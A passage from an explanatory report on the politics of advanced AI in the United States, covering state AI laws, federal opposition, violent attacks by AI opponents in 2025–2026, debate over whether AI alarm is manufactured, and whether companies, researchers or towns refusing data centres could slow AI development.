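States have passed most of the American laws on advanced AI. Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, required large AI companies to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents to the state and avoid unreasonable risks of mass casualties, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. New York's governor signed a weaker version in December 2025, which takes effect in January 2027. California passed a comparable law in September 2025. Its author, Scott Wiener, will join Congress in January, as will Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. None of these laws prohibits superintelligence or recursive self-improvement.

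The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He has also said communities which reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor".

The new Congress will find it easier to investigate AI companies than to regulate them. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election. Trump can also veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

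### Violence

Opponents of AI have committed some violence, though far less than de Garis predicted. In July 2025 two members of Extinction Rebellion sprayed slogans on Meta's offices in New York, according to amNewYork's *Climate activists arrested inside Moynihan Train Hall after they vandalize Meta offices*. That November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a co-founder of Stop AI. The group said it had expelled him and warned the police because he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence.

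Two attacks in April 2026 were more serious. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". A few days later, a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had taken part in PauseAI's online discussions, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

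The two attacks belong to different traditions. The gunman in Indianapolis was apparently angry about a particular building, as the Luddites were about particular machines. The attack on Altman more closely resembles Kaczynski's bombings, or those of the group that targeted nanotechnologists in Mexico. Hughes thought believers in the Singularity were too peaceful for such attacks. He has so far mostly been right about the campaign groups' members, but groups that warn the public that everyone may soon die cannot control who hears the warning.

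### Is the alarm manufactured?

Trump has called the warnings about AI a hoax. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) put "protests" in quotation marks, implying that organisers had staged them. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. According to Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, some critics on the left argue instead that companies talk up a race to AGI to keep investors, frighten regulators into submission and win military contracts.

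The complaint about money is partly right. Anthropic has paid for much of the political campaign for regulation, and wealthy donors support many of the non-profits that warn about extinction. But the protesters include people who gave up well-paid jobs at these companies, and they have demonstrated outside Anthropic as often as outside OpenAI. A company is unlikely to have organised the marches to advertise its product, because the ban demanded by their slogan, "Ban RSI", would outlaw its plans. The fear is also older than Anthropic. In 2018, one American in eight already picked a survey answer that mentioned extinction.

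The charge is weakest against the opponents of data centres. Local citizens proposed most of their ballot measures, and Data Center Resistance, which is not a neutral group, says the industry outspent them by about 100 to 1.

The protesters can be sincere and still be wrong, as the people who feared recombinant DNA in 1976 were.

### Who could refuse

Competition helped the campaign against GM food, because the first supermarket to drop it put pressure on the rest to follow. But competition discourages AI companies from pausing, because the first to pause would give the others customers and a technical lead. Zack Davis, a former software engineer who marched on 14 November, told a reporter that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States does, China gets ahead (Zougla.gr, 2026).

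This is why Stop the AI Race asked for promises that would bind each company only if the rest joined in. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January whether he would support a pause on those terms and answered, "I think so." This was easy to say, since he would not have to act until all his competitors had agreed.

The companies' researchers may be better able to refuse than their customers, because they are few, hard to replace and able to find other work. OpenAI's employees have already made its president hold back $25 million, which is more than any march has achieved. But they did not stop a training run, and David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that warns about AI, doubted that the protests would sway Anthropic's staff, some of whom had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

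Towns can also refuse data centres, and this is the closest parallel to GM food. A few decision-makers control something the industry needs, most residents lose little by saying no, and nobody has to believe in superintelligence. But Tesco's suppliers had no equivalent buyer to turn to, whereas a developer that one town rejects can try another, as happened in Tucson. The National Law Review reports that data centres which already have permits may become more valuable, because new limits protect them from competition. Refusals would noticeably slow AI research only if there were enough of them to make computing power scarce everywhere. Voters in Arkansas and North Dakota were due to decide on further measures in December.
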